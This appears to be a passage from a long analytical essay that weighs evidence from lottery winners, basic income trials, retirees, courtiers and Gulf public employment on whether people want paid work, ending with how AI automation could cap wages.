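The study with the $7.2 million average is a postal survey of winners in Ohio and Iowa. For *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao analysed replies from 117 people who had not yet retired when they won. Of these, 100 kept working and 17 stopped. In 1999 dollars the prizes averaged $3.63 million, but they ran from $23,000 to $31.8 million, and the people who kept working had won $2.59 million on average. From these figures one can work out the average prize, in millions, of the 17 who stopped:

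(117 × 3.63 − 100 × 2.59) / 17 ≈ 9.7

So the people who quit had won nearly four times as much as the people who stayed.

"Kept working" also includes the about 10% of the sample who had started a business, and others who had gone part-time or taken a break. Only 63% stayed full-time with the same employer.

The response rate was 16%. Winners receive many letters from strangers asking for something, so many probably threw the questionnaire away. Another 174 packets came back because the address was wrong, and winners who had quit and moved would have been harder to reach. Arvey and colleagues found that early and late respondents gave similar answers, and that the respondents they could identify had won about as much as other winners. This makes bias from prize size less likely, but it doesn't show that people who had quit were as likely to reply as people who were still working.

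### Why a modest prize proves little

Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records to follow 90,731 Americans aged 21 to 64 who had won at least $30,000 in a state lottery (*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*). Tax records include winners who would not have replied to a mailed survey. To separate the effect of the prize from other changes over the same period, they compared people who had just won with people who would win in a later year.

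Most of these prizes were far too small to live on. The median was $68,000 before tax, which left about $44,000 for each adult in the household after tax. To turn a prize into a yearly income, Golosov and colleagues assumed that winners spread it evenly over the rest of their lives. The yearly amount is then

*a* = *L* × *r* / ((1 + *r*) × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ))

where *L* is the prize after tax, *r* is the interest rate after inflation, and *n* is the number of years the money has to last. Suppose a woman of 44 earns $35,000 a year and wins $44,000 after tax. If she plans to live to 80 and earns 2.5% interest, *n* is 37 and she can spend about $1,800 of her winnings a year. That is 5% of her salary. She will keep her job even if she hates every minute of it, and a survey will count her among the winners who chose to go on working. To replace her whole salary, she would have to win about $860,000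 after tax.

Golosov and colleagues found that when winners' unearned income rose by a dollar a year, their household's earnings fell by about 50 cents. The woman in the example would therefore earn about $900 less a year, or a little over a week's work. The fall was 31 cents for the quarter of winners with the lowest incomes before the win and 67 cents for the quarter with the highest. But poorer winners were more likely to stop working altogether. An extra $100,000 of wealth reduced the chance of being employed by about 5 percentage points in the poorest quarter and 2 in the richest.

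A drop of 50 cents per dollar is large, and it suggests that many Americans would happily do less paid work. But it doesn't show whether they would give it up entirely.

### The biggest winners

Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote provide better evidence on that in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*. They surveyed people who won a Massachusetts lottery between 1984 and 1988. The state paid the prizes in yearly instalments over 20 years, so winning was much like getting a second salary. Only 42% replied, and bigger winners were less likely to. But those in the main sample gave the researchers access to their Social Security records, so the earnings figures don't depend on memory.

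The sample included 43 people who had won more than $2 million. On average they received $160,000 a year, about nine times what they had earned in the year before the win. The share with any earnings fell from 70% in that year to 33% six years after the win. Some would have stopped working anyway, since their average age when they won was 50. In a comparison group of people who had won only small, one-off prizes, the share with earnings fell from 69% to 57% over the same years. So the prize probably accounts for about 25 points of the 37-point fall among the big winners.

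About 30 of these 43 people had been earning, and about 14 were earning six years later. If nearly everyone had an innate wish for an employer, more of them should have stayed in their jobs, since they could have had both the job and the money. Some of the 14 may not have had an employer, because the published figures don't separate wages from business income. Still, several people with no financial need to work evidently kept working for years. The exact shares deserve little weight, because there were only 43 people and the largest winners were the least likely to answer.

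In earlier surveys by the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan, people who won more were more likely to quit work, but the share of million-dollar winners who quit varied widely. Arvey and colleagues cite his 1978 book, in which nearly 80% of people who won $1 million quit, compared with about 25% of those who won $50,000. In his later survey of 576 American winners, only 11% stopped working, including about one in four of the 139 people who had won $1 million or more, according to For Work / Against Work, a website that collects research on attitudes to work. A million dollars bought less in the 1980s than in the 1970s, but inflation can't explain a gap that wide.

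European winners seem to cut back less than American ones. In Sweden, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that prizes reduced earnings modestly, immediately and permanently. They estimate that each dollar of unearned income lowers a person's lifetime earnings by 17 cents if it arrives at age 20 and by 4 cents at 60. In the Netherlands, Picchio, Suetens and van Ours found in *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* (2015) that winners worked shorter hours but were not very likely to leave work. When Golosov and colleagues compared their results with both studies using the same measures, the American response was still noticeably larger. None of this research explains why, but a response that differs this much between rich countries depends on more than human nature.

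### What winners do with their freedom

According to Chan and colleagues, many Swedish lottery winners kept their jobs but took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, while others shortened their hours.

American winners also changed which jobs they took. Golosov and colleagues ranked employers by average wage and found that an extra $10,000 a year of unearned income did not make winners who remained employees any more likely to change jobs. But it made them about 2 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying employer, and about 2 points less likely to have moved to a higher-paying one. They were probably giving up pay for something else, such as easier hours or more pleasant work. In Coase's terms, the prize let them avoid conditions they had previously accepted for the pay premium.

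Extra wealth led few employees to become self-employed, though one might expect many to do so if having a boss were the main thing people disliked about employment. An extra $100,000 raised an employee's chance of moving into self-employment that paid $15,000 or less by about half a percentage point, from a base of about 3%. It did not affect the chance of starting a business that earned more than that. Total income from self-employment fell, presumably because people who already ran businesses also wanted more time off.

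The few winners who started small businesses may have valued independence enough to accept a low income, and Golosov and colleagues think this is likely. Most winners seem to have wanted free time and a nicer job more than to be their own boss. This is evidence against the idea that people strongly dislike, or strongly want, working for an employer.

Arvey and colleagues also asked winners how important work was in their lives. Among people who had won little, the answer made no difference to whether they quit, since they couldn't afford to. Among big winners, those who considered work central to life were much more likely to keep working. The researchers asked after the win, so some people may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had done. Even so, the results suggest that people differ a great deal in how attached they are to work. One 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million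 wrote that the lottery was "just a bonus that came my way" and wouldn't affect his work habits.

The bus driver accepts an employer's directions without needing the wage, but he may do so for the company and status the job gives him. Both depend partly on what other people do. A winner who quits at 40 may have little company on weekdays because most people his age are at work. Quitting might be more attractive if everyone had won at once.

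### "Would you work anyway?"

Few people win the lottery, so researchers have more often asked people to imagine a windfall. In 1955 the sociologists Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss reported that 80% of 401 employed American men said they would keep working if they inherited enough money to live comfortably without a job. Robert Vecchio repeated the exercise with later survey data in 1980 and found that the figure for men was 72%. Highhouse, Zickar and Yankelevich returned to the question in *Would You Work If You Won the Lottery?* (2010) because commentators were still saying that the American work ethic was in decline. In Israel, about 90% of workers in representative samples from 1981 and 1993 said they would keep working, according to For Work / Against Work.

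These answers are about work in general rather than work for an employer, and some people may have answered to sound hardworking. The fall from 80% to 72% is hard to attribute to human nature, which can't have changed in 25 years.

### An offer to leave

In the summer of 2026, Julian Jacobs asked workers to imagine that they could leave their job in return for a guaranteed income. For his paper *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and put the question to the 7,106 who were in the workforce. The first offer was 60% of their current salary, with their health care, pension and leave protected. Each time they refused, the offer rose by 10 percentage points, up to 120%.

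A slight majority had accepted by the time the offer reached 80%, and about 75% had accepted by 100%, but 20% refused even 120%. The share refusing 120% was between 16% and 18% in Britain, Denmark and the United States, and 29% in India, where the online sample was mostly educated people in office jobs.

Jacobs's reasoning resembles Coase's. In simplified form, the lowest offer a worker will accept is

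*T* = *M* + *v*

where *M* is the salary and *v* is the value the worker places on everything else about the job, compared with life without it. Take someone on $60,000 a year. If she leaves for 70% of her salary, *v* is minus $18,000, so on balance the job is a burden that she bears for the money. If she refuses 120%, *v* is more than $12,000. About three-quarters of workers therefore gave answers that make *v* zero or negative, although 81% of respondents said they were satisfied with their jobs. The two answers are compatible. A person can be content with a job, given that she needs one, and still prefer the same income without it.

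This is compatible with the 80 or 90% who say they would work anyway, because the two questions describe different deals. A lottery winner who stays in her job has both the prize and her salary. A respondent in Jacobs's survey must choose between her salary and the guaranteed income, so at an offer of 100%, working would earn her nothing extra. A basic income is more like the prize, because people could keep their salaries as well. So the 75% is not a forecast of how many people would quit if a government introduced one.

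Refusing the offer doesn't show that someone wants an employer, either. The 20% who refused could be attached to their patients, colleagues or reputation. Some may have refused because they expected future pay rises, although Jacobs found that workers under 30, who have the most raises ahead of them, asked for less than older workers.

### Four reasons for working

Jacobs had them rate the importance of several features of work, then sorted 6,224 of them by the feature that mattered most. "Transactional" workers put pay and benefits first. "Intrinsic" workers put purpose, learning or contributing to society first. "Community" workers cared most about belonging and meeting people, and "status-driven" workers about recognition. The last two columns of the table show what they said they would do if they lost their job but had a basic income. They could choose several activities.

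| Main motive | Share of workers | Median offer needed to leave | Refused 120% | Would volunteer or care for others | Would seek paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 90% of salary | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Transactional | 26% | 80% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 70% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

Among transactional workers, 79% also chose rest, hobbies or travel.

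Jacobs concludes that most people work mainly for reasons other than money, but this depends partly on how he handled ties. About a third of the workers he classified gave their top score to two or three motives. He assigned each of them to whichever of those motives the fewest people had rated so highly, so workers who cared just as much about pay were often put in another group. The 26% he classified as working mainly for money is therefore probably too low.

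Workers' motives also make a fairly small difference to how much money they would need to leave. After adjusting for income, occupation and other characteristics, Jacobs estimates that intrinsic workers required 2 to 6% of salary more than transactional workers, or about $1,100 to $3,500 a year for someone on $60,000. The higher estimate accounts for people who refused every offer. Even among workers who put purpose or learning first, more than half would leave for 90% of their pay.

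Perhaps the intrinsic workers think they can find purpose elsewhere. More than half said they would volunteer or look after someone, which fits a need to be useful that doesn't depend on having an employer. Status-driven workers would leave for the least money but were also the most likely to look for other paid work. They seem to want a better position more than their current one. Jacobs combined looking for a job with starting a business, so we can't tell from the last column how many people would want another boss. Only 11% of the transactional workers said they would look for another full-time job.

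Jacobs argues that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers but would not be sufficient, because it can't replace what people value in their jobs besides pay. That follows for the minority who refused 100%. The other three-quarters said they would make the exchange, but we can't infer from their answers how they would feel if someone else made the choice for them.

Google DeepMind supported the survey. Jacobs is affiliated with both the company and Oxford, and Chan and colleagues also work at the company. Because Google DeepMind builds AI, it has an interest in what people believe about losing their jobs to AI, though it isn't obvious which result would suit the company best.

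The more serious weakness is that none of Jacobs's respondents had to leave a job. A teacher could say that she would never abandon her pupils, or that she would quit within days, without having to act on her answer. The refugees, by contrast, actually turned down cash to keep working. The first offer may also have influenced the answers. Someone who would have left for 40% of her salary had no chance to say so, and someone who noticed that each refusal brought a better offer may have kept refusing.

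### Trials of a basic income

People in basic income trials receive real money and make real choices about work. Three recent trials have paid people for at least two years.

| Trial | Payment | Length | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 on low incomes |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya | about $22.50 a month | 2 or 12 years | every adult in 124 villages |
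| Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, Germany | €1,200 a month | 3 years | 122 adults aged 21 to 40 who lived alone |

The American trial began in 2020, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among its funders. It compared people who received $1,000 a month with a control group of 2,000 people who received $50 a month. In 2024 the economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported that the people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower. They used most of the extra time for leisure, and the researchers found no sign that they had moved to better jobs.

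With the payment, people worked a little less, but few stopped working. The payment couldn't have supported most of them by itself, so this is roughly what one would expect whether they loved or hated their jobs. Recipients were less stressed in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second.

In a German basic income trial, recipients worked about 40 hours a week on average, the same as a comparison group of about 1,600 people. The recipients were more satisfied with their lives, had better mental health, and were more likely to change jobs. When the results came out in 2025, supporters of a basic income took them as proof that it doesn't make people lazy. An association that campaigns for a basic income ran the trial, but researchers at DIW, an economic institute in Berlin, analyzed the results.

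A sample of 122 is too small to settle the matter. If people's weekly hours typically differ from the average by about 10, the average for 122 people could easily be off by

2 × 10 / √122 ≈ 1.8

hours through chance alone. A fall of 1.3 hours, as in the American trial, could go unnoticed. The German trial makes it unlikely that young single workers cut their hours drastically, but it can't rule out that they cut them a little.

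The Kenyan trial paid far less in dollars, but to much poorer people, and it included whole villages. Abhijit Banerjee and his colleagues found that after about two years, villagers were not working less overall. They did less wage work and more work for themselves, often in new shops and other small businesses. Recipients were also somewhat less likely to be hungry, ill or depressed when researchers phoned them during the Covid-19 pandemic.

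Like the Ethiopians who received grants, the Kenyans moved towards self-employment, but they did so without any business training. This makes it more likely that poor people take casual wage work partly because they can't afford to start their own businesses. They may have switched because a shop pays better than weeding someone else's field, though, rather than because they dislike employers. The Kenyan businesses may also be short-lived, as most of the Ethiopian ones were.

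### Three years or a lifetime

A payment that ends after three years is worth much less than a permanent one. Suppose a woman of 30 receives $1,000 a month for three years, or $36,000. If she spread it over the rest of her life, as Golosov and colleagues assume winners do, she would have about $1,200 a year. A permanent payment would give her $12,000 a year. Low-income lottery winners earned 31 cents less for each dollar of unearned income. At that rate, she would earn about $380 less a year with the temporary payment and $3,700 less with the permanent one.

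The actual fall in the American trial was about $1,500, so recipients evidently didn't spread the money that thinly. Many poor people can't do that because they have bills to pay now. But the calculation suggests that a permanent basic income would reduce paid work by considerably more than the trial did. Imbens and colleagues made a similar point about American experiments in the 1970s, which supplemented poor families' incomes for only three to five years.

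People also have practical reasons not to quit during a trial. A nurse who leaves her post for three years will have to explain the gap when the money stops, and she may have lost her seniority. If the payment were permanent, she could leave without planning her return.

The Kenyan trial provides some direct evidence that the promise of further payments matters. After two years, people in the 12-year villages had received as much money as people in the two-year villages and differed only in what they expected to receive later, but they had started more businesses.

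Paying everyone would also change things that a trial holds fixed. The German recipients lived among people who had to work, so their friends were busy during the day and the norm to work was unchanged. If the whole country had the money, more people might go part-time, and being at home on a weekday would seem less odd. Employers who lost staff might raise wages or make jobs more pleasant, which would bring some people back. The government would also have to fund the payments, and higher taxes on wages would reduce what people gain from working. Lottery studies leave out these effects too, since one winner doesn't change anybody else's wages. To estimate the effect of a basic income, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of their paper, had to combine the lottery results with a model of how households respond to taxes, and still could only put limits on the answer.

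The trials are even harder to apply to a world in which AI does most of the work, because everyone in them could keep a job, look for one or go back to one later. They show what people do when they have both money and the chance to work, but automation might leave people with money and no chance to work.

The Kenyan trial comes closest to a lasting payment for everyone, because every adult in some villages will receive money for 12 years. The payment is only 75 cents a day. A villager can use it to stop weeding someone else's field and open a stall, but she can't live on it without working.

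## People without a market job: retirees, courtiers and Gulf citizens

Unlike the Kenyan villagers, a retired German can live on a regular payment without working, and an 18th-century duke could live on his land and connections. Citizens of the Gulf's oil states have often held well-paid government posts that they didn't have to compete for on the open market. People in these groups could often live on this income for decades, which no basic income trial has yet made possible.

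### Retirement

A pension resembles a basic income that starts in one's sixties. According to Chan and colleagues, it suits most people. Over 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, even though health and income tend to decline at that age. In 2007 the psychologist Mo Wang traced how people's well-being changed as they retired. It changed little for about 70% of them, fell and then recovered for about 25%, and steadily improved for about 5%, often after they left jobs that had made them unhappy. Wang found no group whose well-being fell permanently.

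The samples included only people who survived for about eight years after retiring, so Wang would have missed anyone who died sooner because of retirement or the illness that led to it. Even so, if nearly everyone had an innate wish for an employer, a lasting decline should be common. The wish might, however, fade with age, as some appetites do.

Between 20 and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to retire by illness, a layoff or a relative who needed care. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired willingly, even after researchers adjust for differences in health, income and type of job. It is hard to adjust for health completely, because someone who retires with a back injury has lost their health as well as their job. Wang's results suggest that many of these people eventually recover, because otherwise such a large group should have shown up in the data as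 a lasting decline.

Retirement also seems to dull the mind. People whose memory is already failing may retire early, so comparing retirees with workers of the same age would exaggerate the effect. In 2010 Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis avoided this problem by using differences between countries' pension rules, which lead people to retire at different ages regardless of their memory. They found that early retirement caused a significant drop in cognitive ability, and other researchers have since found the same within the United States and Britain.

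Most retirees evidently stay satisfied even as their memory gets somewhat worse. This decline is a good reason to keep busy, but it isn't evidence that people crave activity. Muscles also waste without exercise, yet many people are content to be inactive.

On average, retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose. But people who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gain purpose. These workers took the most orders, so if taking orders gave people purpose, they should have lost the most.

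Volunteering appears to replace much of what a job provides. Older people who volunteer tend to have higher life satisfaction, more purpose and better health. The benefits appear at one hour a week, and more than two adds little. They are greater when volunteers feel appreciated, which is consistent with a need to be useful. Grandparents who occasionally look after grandchildren also tend to have better mental health, while raising them full-time often brings stress. Healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer in the first place, so much of this research probably overstates the effect. But if even part of the effect is real, people can get these benefits from far less than a 40-hour week.

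### Retiring from unemployment

Most retirees are content, unlike most unemployed people, though neither group has a job. The groups also differ in age, wealth and much else, which makes it hard to tell why one is more content. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) addresses this problem by following people who went directly from unemployment to retirement. It uses a German survey that asked the same people every year from 1984 to 2009 to rate their lives from 0 to 10.

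| Situation before retiring | People | Life satisfaction the year before | Life satisfaction on retiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2,115 | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Unemployed for at least two years | 696 | 6.12 | 6.47 |

The change for the unemployed, compared with the change for the employed, was therefore

(6.47 − 6.12) − (7.16 − 7.17) = 0.36

After allowing for changes in health, income and family, the difference was still between a quarter and a third of a point. This is about twice the gain newlyweds report, according to press coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014).

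Very little else had changed for these people. Their incomes rose by only 6%. They still had no employer, and they had no more company, structure in their days or usefulness to others than before. If an unmet innate need for any of these things had made them unhappy, they should have remained unhappy. The difference was that nobody expected them to have a job any more. Hetschko and colleagues describe this as moving from a social category in which able people should work to one in which they needn't.

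A Europe-wide study that Chan and colleagues cite found that depression fell by 23% when people passed their own country's early retirement age, without a significant increase in government payments or social activities. Countries set that age by law, and a biological change, such as an innate need to work fading at around 60, would be unlikely to follow national pension rules.

Security is a better rival explanation. A pension lasts for life, while an unemployed person may worry about the next benefit decision, so Fryer would also have predicted an improvement. Relief from job hunting may play a part too. People who had been looking for work just before they retired seemed to gain more than the rest, though this could be chance. Many others were already under little pressure to find work, because between 1986 and 2008 Germany let unemployed people over 58 draw benefits without having to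 accept job offers.

Hetschko and colleagues concluded that failing to meet the norm was "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. In a summary for VoxEU, they attributed most of the harm to it, which is easier to defend. They didn't directly measure how people spent their days, and they included only people who said they didn't intend to work again, which excluded those who had officially retired but still wanted a job.

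They also reported, on a poster about the research, that men gained more than women, as one would expect if the norm affects men more. But men gained more only among people with no earlier spell of unemployment, where they gained 0.35 points and women almost nothing. Among those who had been unemployed before, women gained 0.36 points and men 0.28.

The security explanation fits other findings less well. In 2003 the economist Andrew Clark showed that the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people in Britain was narrower in regions where unemployment was high. Other researchers found the same in Germany, Australia and South Africa. Unemployed people in such regions have worse prospects, so they should feel worse than unemployed people elsewhere if insecurity is the main problem, but better if the main problem is the norm, because more of their neighbours are also out of work.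 Unemployment also hurts less when a person's partner is out of work and in places where fewer people vote to cut unemployment benefits.

The gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people may narrow partly because people who still have jobs sometimes feel worse when those around them lose theirs. Losing work alongside others also does not always make it easier. Almost everyone in Marienthal lost their jobs together, and the village was still poor and miserable. In the Danish research on plant closures, losing a job raised the risk of death more where local unemployment was high.

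These findings are the best evidence that much of the unhappiness of unemployment comes from the norm to work, but they don't rule out a role for human nature. People may be born caring what their neighbours think of them, and learn from their society that an adult needs a job to be respectable at 50 but not at 70.

### Versailles and other leisured societies

Societies have not always admired people with jobs. New Escapologist's *Spiritual Contamination* (2024) quotes the writers Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek on the "leisure class" that the sociologist Thorstein Veblen described in 1899. Its members displayed their rank partly by not working, and having a job would have embarrassed them.

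People without a market job don't necessarily spend their time well. In *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* (2026), an essay in Asterisk, Clara Collier asks what people would do if machines did all the necessary work, and looks to the court of Versailles for an answer. She relies mainly on the duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV who had access to the finest plays and music in Europe but spent much of his life in disputes over who could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear a particular hat in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there. The historian Antoine Lilti found that even the famous Paris salons were mostly for political gossip. Catherine the Great, who was far more intelligent and open-minded than Saint-Simon, described much the same life at the Russian court.

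Collier concludes that people don't need work to have a meaningful life, but they do need the respect of their peers. She also concludes that when people can't earn respect through what they do, they get it from the group they belong to, so they spend their time guarding its membership and their place in it. She thinks paid jobs freed people from this. In the introduction to the same issue, Asterisk's *All Work and No Play* (2026), she and her co-editor praise employment for being "cold" and "impersonal".

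Memoirs are a biased source for this, because a duke who was bored by precedence and preferred life on his estate had little reason to write hundreds of pages about the court. Saint-Simon was also, as Collier says, a disappointed man. Lilti read a much wider range of papers, but people put gossip in letters because it is news, so gossip may take up a larger share of the letters than of the evenings they describe.

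Versailles also wasn't really a world without work. Courtiers who wanted land or a lucrative position had to get it through personal connections, ultimately with the king. Intrigue was how they made a living, and attending the king was similar to having a boss. If everyone at Versailles had received the same guaranteed income regardless of the king's favor, some would surely have gone home. Collier herself cites the sociologist Norbert Elias for the point that courts grew out of centuries of feudal institutions, and are not what people revert to whenever they stop working.

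Her second case is a better test because the women in it were financially comfortable and did not need to please anyone for money, except perhaps their husbands. In the early 1980s the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied upper-class women in an American Midwestern city, only one of whom had a job. They spent much of their time on the boards of operas, hospitals and charities, mostly raising funds. About a third disliked it but felt they had to do it. One said she was satisfied by "that illusion of being useful", and several doubted that they achieved much.

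These women are evidence that people need to be useful, or at least to feel useful. Saint-Simon isn't, because he wanted people to honour him for his birth and not for anything he contributed. Both wanted standing among their peers, and their societies determined how they could get it. French dukes got it from precedence, rich American women from charity boards, and other gentlemen of leisure from science. Charles Darwin lived on family money and spent eight years studying barnacles. He is no more typical than Saint-Simon, but he shows that a private income doesn't have to lead to quarrels over etiquette.

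Collier's third case undermines her claim about jobs. In the late 1950s the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End. They spent their evenings talking and gambling with the same relatives and childhood friends, distrusted outsiders, and bullied boys who did too well at school. They were as clannish as Collier would predict of people who don't get respect from work, but nearly all the men had jobs. Having an employer evidently wasn't enough to free them from this clannishness. Their dead-end jobs earned them no respect, and anyone who wanted a career had probably moved away.

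Today's retirees are a far larger group than any of these, and most of them don't live like courtiers. They may still be respected for their careers, which wouldn't be true of a generation that never worked.

Collier is more convincing about what people like in their jobs. She cites the radio host Studs Terkel's interviews with Chicago workers from the early 1970s. Farm labourers and advertising executives alike complained of being treated like robots, and workers hated it when bosses spied on or talked down to them. The happiest were skilled, respected and useful to their communities. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss, whose research Collier also uses, writes in *A Post-Pandemic Update and the Future of Work* that most Americans take pride in being good workers but are happy to leave at the end of the day. They seem to put up with supervision while valuing the respect that work brings.

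### Government jobs in the Gulf

In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Foreigners did most of the work in private firms, and still do. Chan and colleagues call these public jobs for citizens "state-guaranteed employment" and say they were widespread until the oil price fell in 2014.

They cite a 2025 study in which public employees in Arab countries reported being happier and more satisfied than private employees. The study attributes this to job security, higher pay and lighter workloads. Because it covers more than the rich Gulf states and compares only public and private employees, it can't show whether Gulf citizens prefer a government job to the same money without one. Collier wondered how Gulf men live without much pressure to work, but was still looking for good ethnographic research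 on them.

Young people in Saudi Arabia have often stayed unemployed while they waited for a public post, although they could have taken a private job. Their reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a graduate expects to work for *N* years and can get a public post paying *G* a year if she waits for *k* years. If she can't switch later, the lowest private salary that would leave her no worse off is

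*R* = *G* × (*N* − *k*) / *N*

With a public salary of 100, a 30-year career and a two-year wait, *R* is about 93. A private firm that pays 60 could not hire her, even if 60 is a decent wage and she has nothing against private firms. Her reservation wage is high because the government's offer is high. Lighter work and better security in the public post would raise it further.

Still, the waiting suggests that most of these young people did not urgently want an employer. Someone who did would have taken a private job in the meantime, or at least would not have sat at home for two years to get a better one. The young people could presumably afford to wait because their families supported them.

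Government posts in the Gulf look more like a way of sharing oil income than a response to citizens wanting to work. If a ministry pays 100 to someone whose work is worth 40, the other 60 is a share of the oil income that the person receives only by holding the job. Governments could pay that share out directly, as some funds elsewhere do. They may prefer jobs because a salary looks earned and lets citizens satisfy the norm to work, or because jobs give the state power over them. To find out what citizens want, a government could let some of them keep their salaries and stay at home. If most still came in, they would value something about the job besides the salary, although it might be the company and the title rather than the work.

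The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men in conservation work during the Depression, shows that public jobs can do lasting good without being generous. Participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes, although researchers found no effect on their wages at first. The men probably benefited from regular food and training as well as from having a job.

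The Gulf arrangement became harder to afford when oil revenue fell. Governments tried to move citizens into private firms, but many lacked the skills employers wanted and would not accept the wages offered. When governments also cut subsidies on necessities, people protested, and the authorities often responded with repression. Citizens had little bargaining power because governments funded by oil didn't depend much on their taxes or firms on their labour, since firms could hire foreigners.

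Chan and colleagues compare this with marriage. Women who earn their own money are more likely to leave an unhappy marriage, but not a happy one. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children. These are reasons to want an income that nobody else can take away. A job can provide such an income, but the Gulf jobs left people dependent on a single payer.

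### Choice, substitutes and norms

Chan and colleagues conclude from all these groups that how people fare without ordinary jobs depends on whether they chose their situation, whether they can get the latent benefits of employment elsewhere, and what their society expects of them. They do not list a wish for an employer among these factors, and their review contains little evidence that people have such a wish.

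The evidence that choice matters comes from retirees and mothers. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even worse than mothers who worked out of financial need and would rather have been at home. But the German study fits this poorly. Most of its unemployed people probably had to retire, because the law required those on means-tested benefits to take a pension as soon as they qualified, yet they became happier. On their poster, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb add that the gain was even larger for people whose retirement was an outside event. Whether people choose a change seems to matter less than whether it brings them closer to the life they, or their neighbours, think they should have.

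Substitutes for a job's structure, company and activity also seem helpful but not essential. Germans who retired from a job lost all three, yet their average life satisfaction didn't change. Some of them presumably took up other things. Germans who had been unemployed before retirement became more satisfied when they retired, although as far as anyone knows they hadn't taken up anything. An Australian comparison of Jahoda's and Fryer's theories found that money worries were the best predictor of unemployed people's well-being. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not.

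The case for norms is therefore the strongest of the three, although it rests mainly on European surveys of people in their fifties and sixties. A comparison of 29 studies also found that unemployment does more harm in countries where the norm to work is stronger.

Chan and colleagues call purely financial measures such as a basic income "highly insufficient", which is more than they have shown. They left out the basic income trials because most participants still needed to work. The most contented people in their review, the retirees, live largely on regular payments that don't require them to work. Chan and colleagues all work at Google DeepMind, and they write that their views are not necessarily the company's.

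They have a better argument about timing. If AI takes only some people's jobs, the norm of working will probably survive, and those without work will feel the full loss of status. A translator who loses her job at 45 while her neighbours still work would be in the same position as the unemployed Germans before they retired, with about 20 years to go until her pension. If most of her neighbours lost their jobs too, the British findings suggest she would feel the loss of status less, but she would still have the same bills to pay.

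## Jobs and incomes if AI does most of the work

For now, most people who lose a job to AI are in the translator's position, because their neighbours still have work. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). It had fallen slightly from October, mainly because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*).

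Companies also announced plans to cut 75,321 jobs, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), published by the consultancy that counts such announcements. They blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts, and for 142,393 between January and November, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The January to November total is fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. Some companies may blame AI because it sounds better than falling sales, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that labour data don't support the AI explanation. But the count leaves out people companies didn't hire because AI could do the work.

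AI has not replaced most workers yet. If it does, an innate drive to work won't be enough to keep them in paid jobs.

### Why wanting to work doesn't secure a living

A job needs someone willing to pay for it, however much people want to do it. Some lift operators probably loved their work, but building owners stopped paying for it once passengers could press the buttons themselves. People who predict that jobs will survive because humans crave them are making a claim only about labour supply, which is how much work people offer at each wage.

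Suppose a woman earns $20 an hour checking invoices, and a machine becomes able to do the work equally well for $2 an hour. Her employer will now pay her at most $2. If she dislikes the work, her reservation wage (the lowest wage she would accept) might be $15, and she will leave, though she might stay for as little as $1 if she loves it. Even then, eight hours at $2 would earn her only $16 a day, too little to live on if her food and rent cost $80 a day.

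More generally, she can keep the task only at a wage *w* for which

*r* ≤ *w* ≤ *m* + *h*

where *r* is her reservation wage, *m* is what the machine costs per hour, and *h* is any extra that customers will pay to have a person do it. A love of work lowers *r*, so it makes her willing to accept less. It does nothing to *m* or *h*, which determine the most she can earn. The same goes for a wish for an employer. Even if nearly everyone had one, it would only help them to underbid the machines.

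Some people could not keep their jobs even by working for nothing. A volunteer needs a desk and a supervisor, and makes mistakes that someone has to correct. If that costs 3 an hour and a machine costs 2, the employer would still choose the machine unless the volunteer paid at least 1 an hour to work there. A few people might do so, as some now pay to spend a weekend on a farm. The idea is not absurd, since more than half of the Rohingya workers gave up money for a week's work, but anyone who paid to work would need another source of income.

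Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, make the same point about wages. The cost of a machine sets a ceiling on what a person can earn by doing the same job, and they call labour economically redundant when people can no longer earn enough to stay alive. To show how quickly this could happen, they suppose that replacing a worker in the hardest job costs $1 billion at first, that keeping a person alive costs $1,000, and that the cost of the machine halves every two years. The machine then becomes cheaper after

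2 × log₂(1,000,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 40 years

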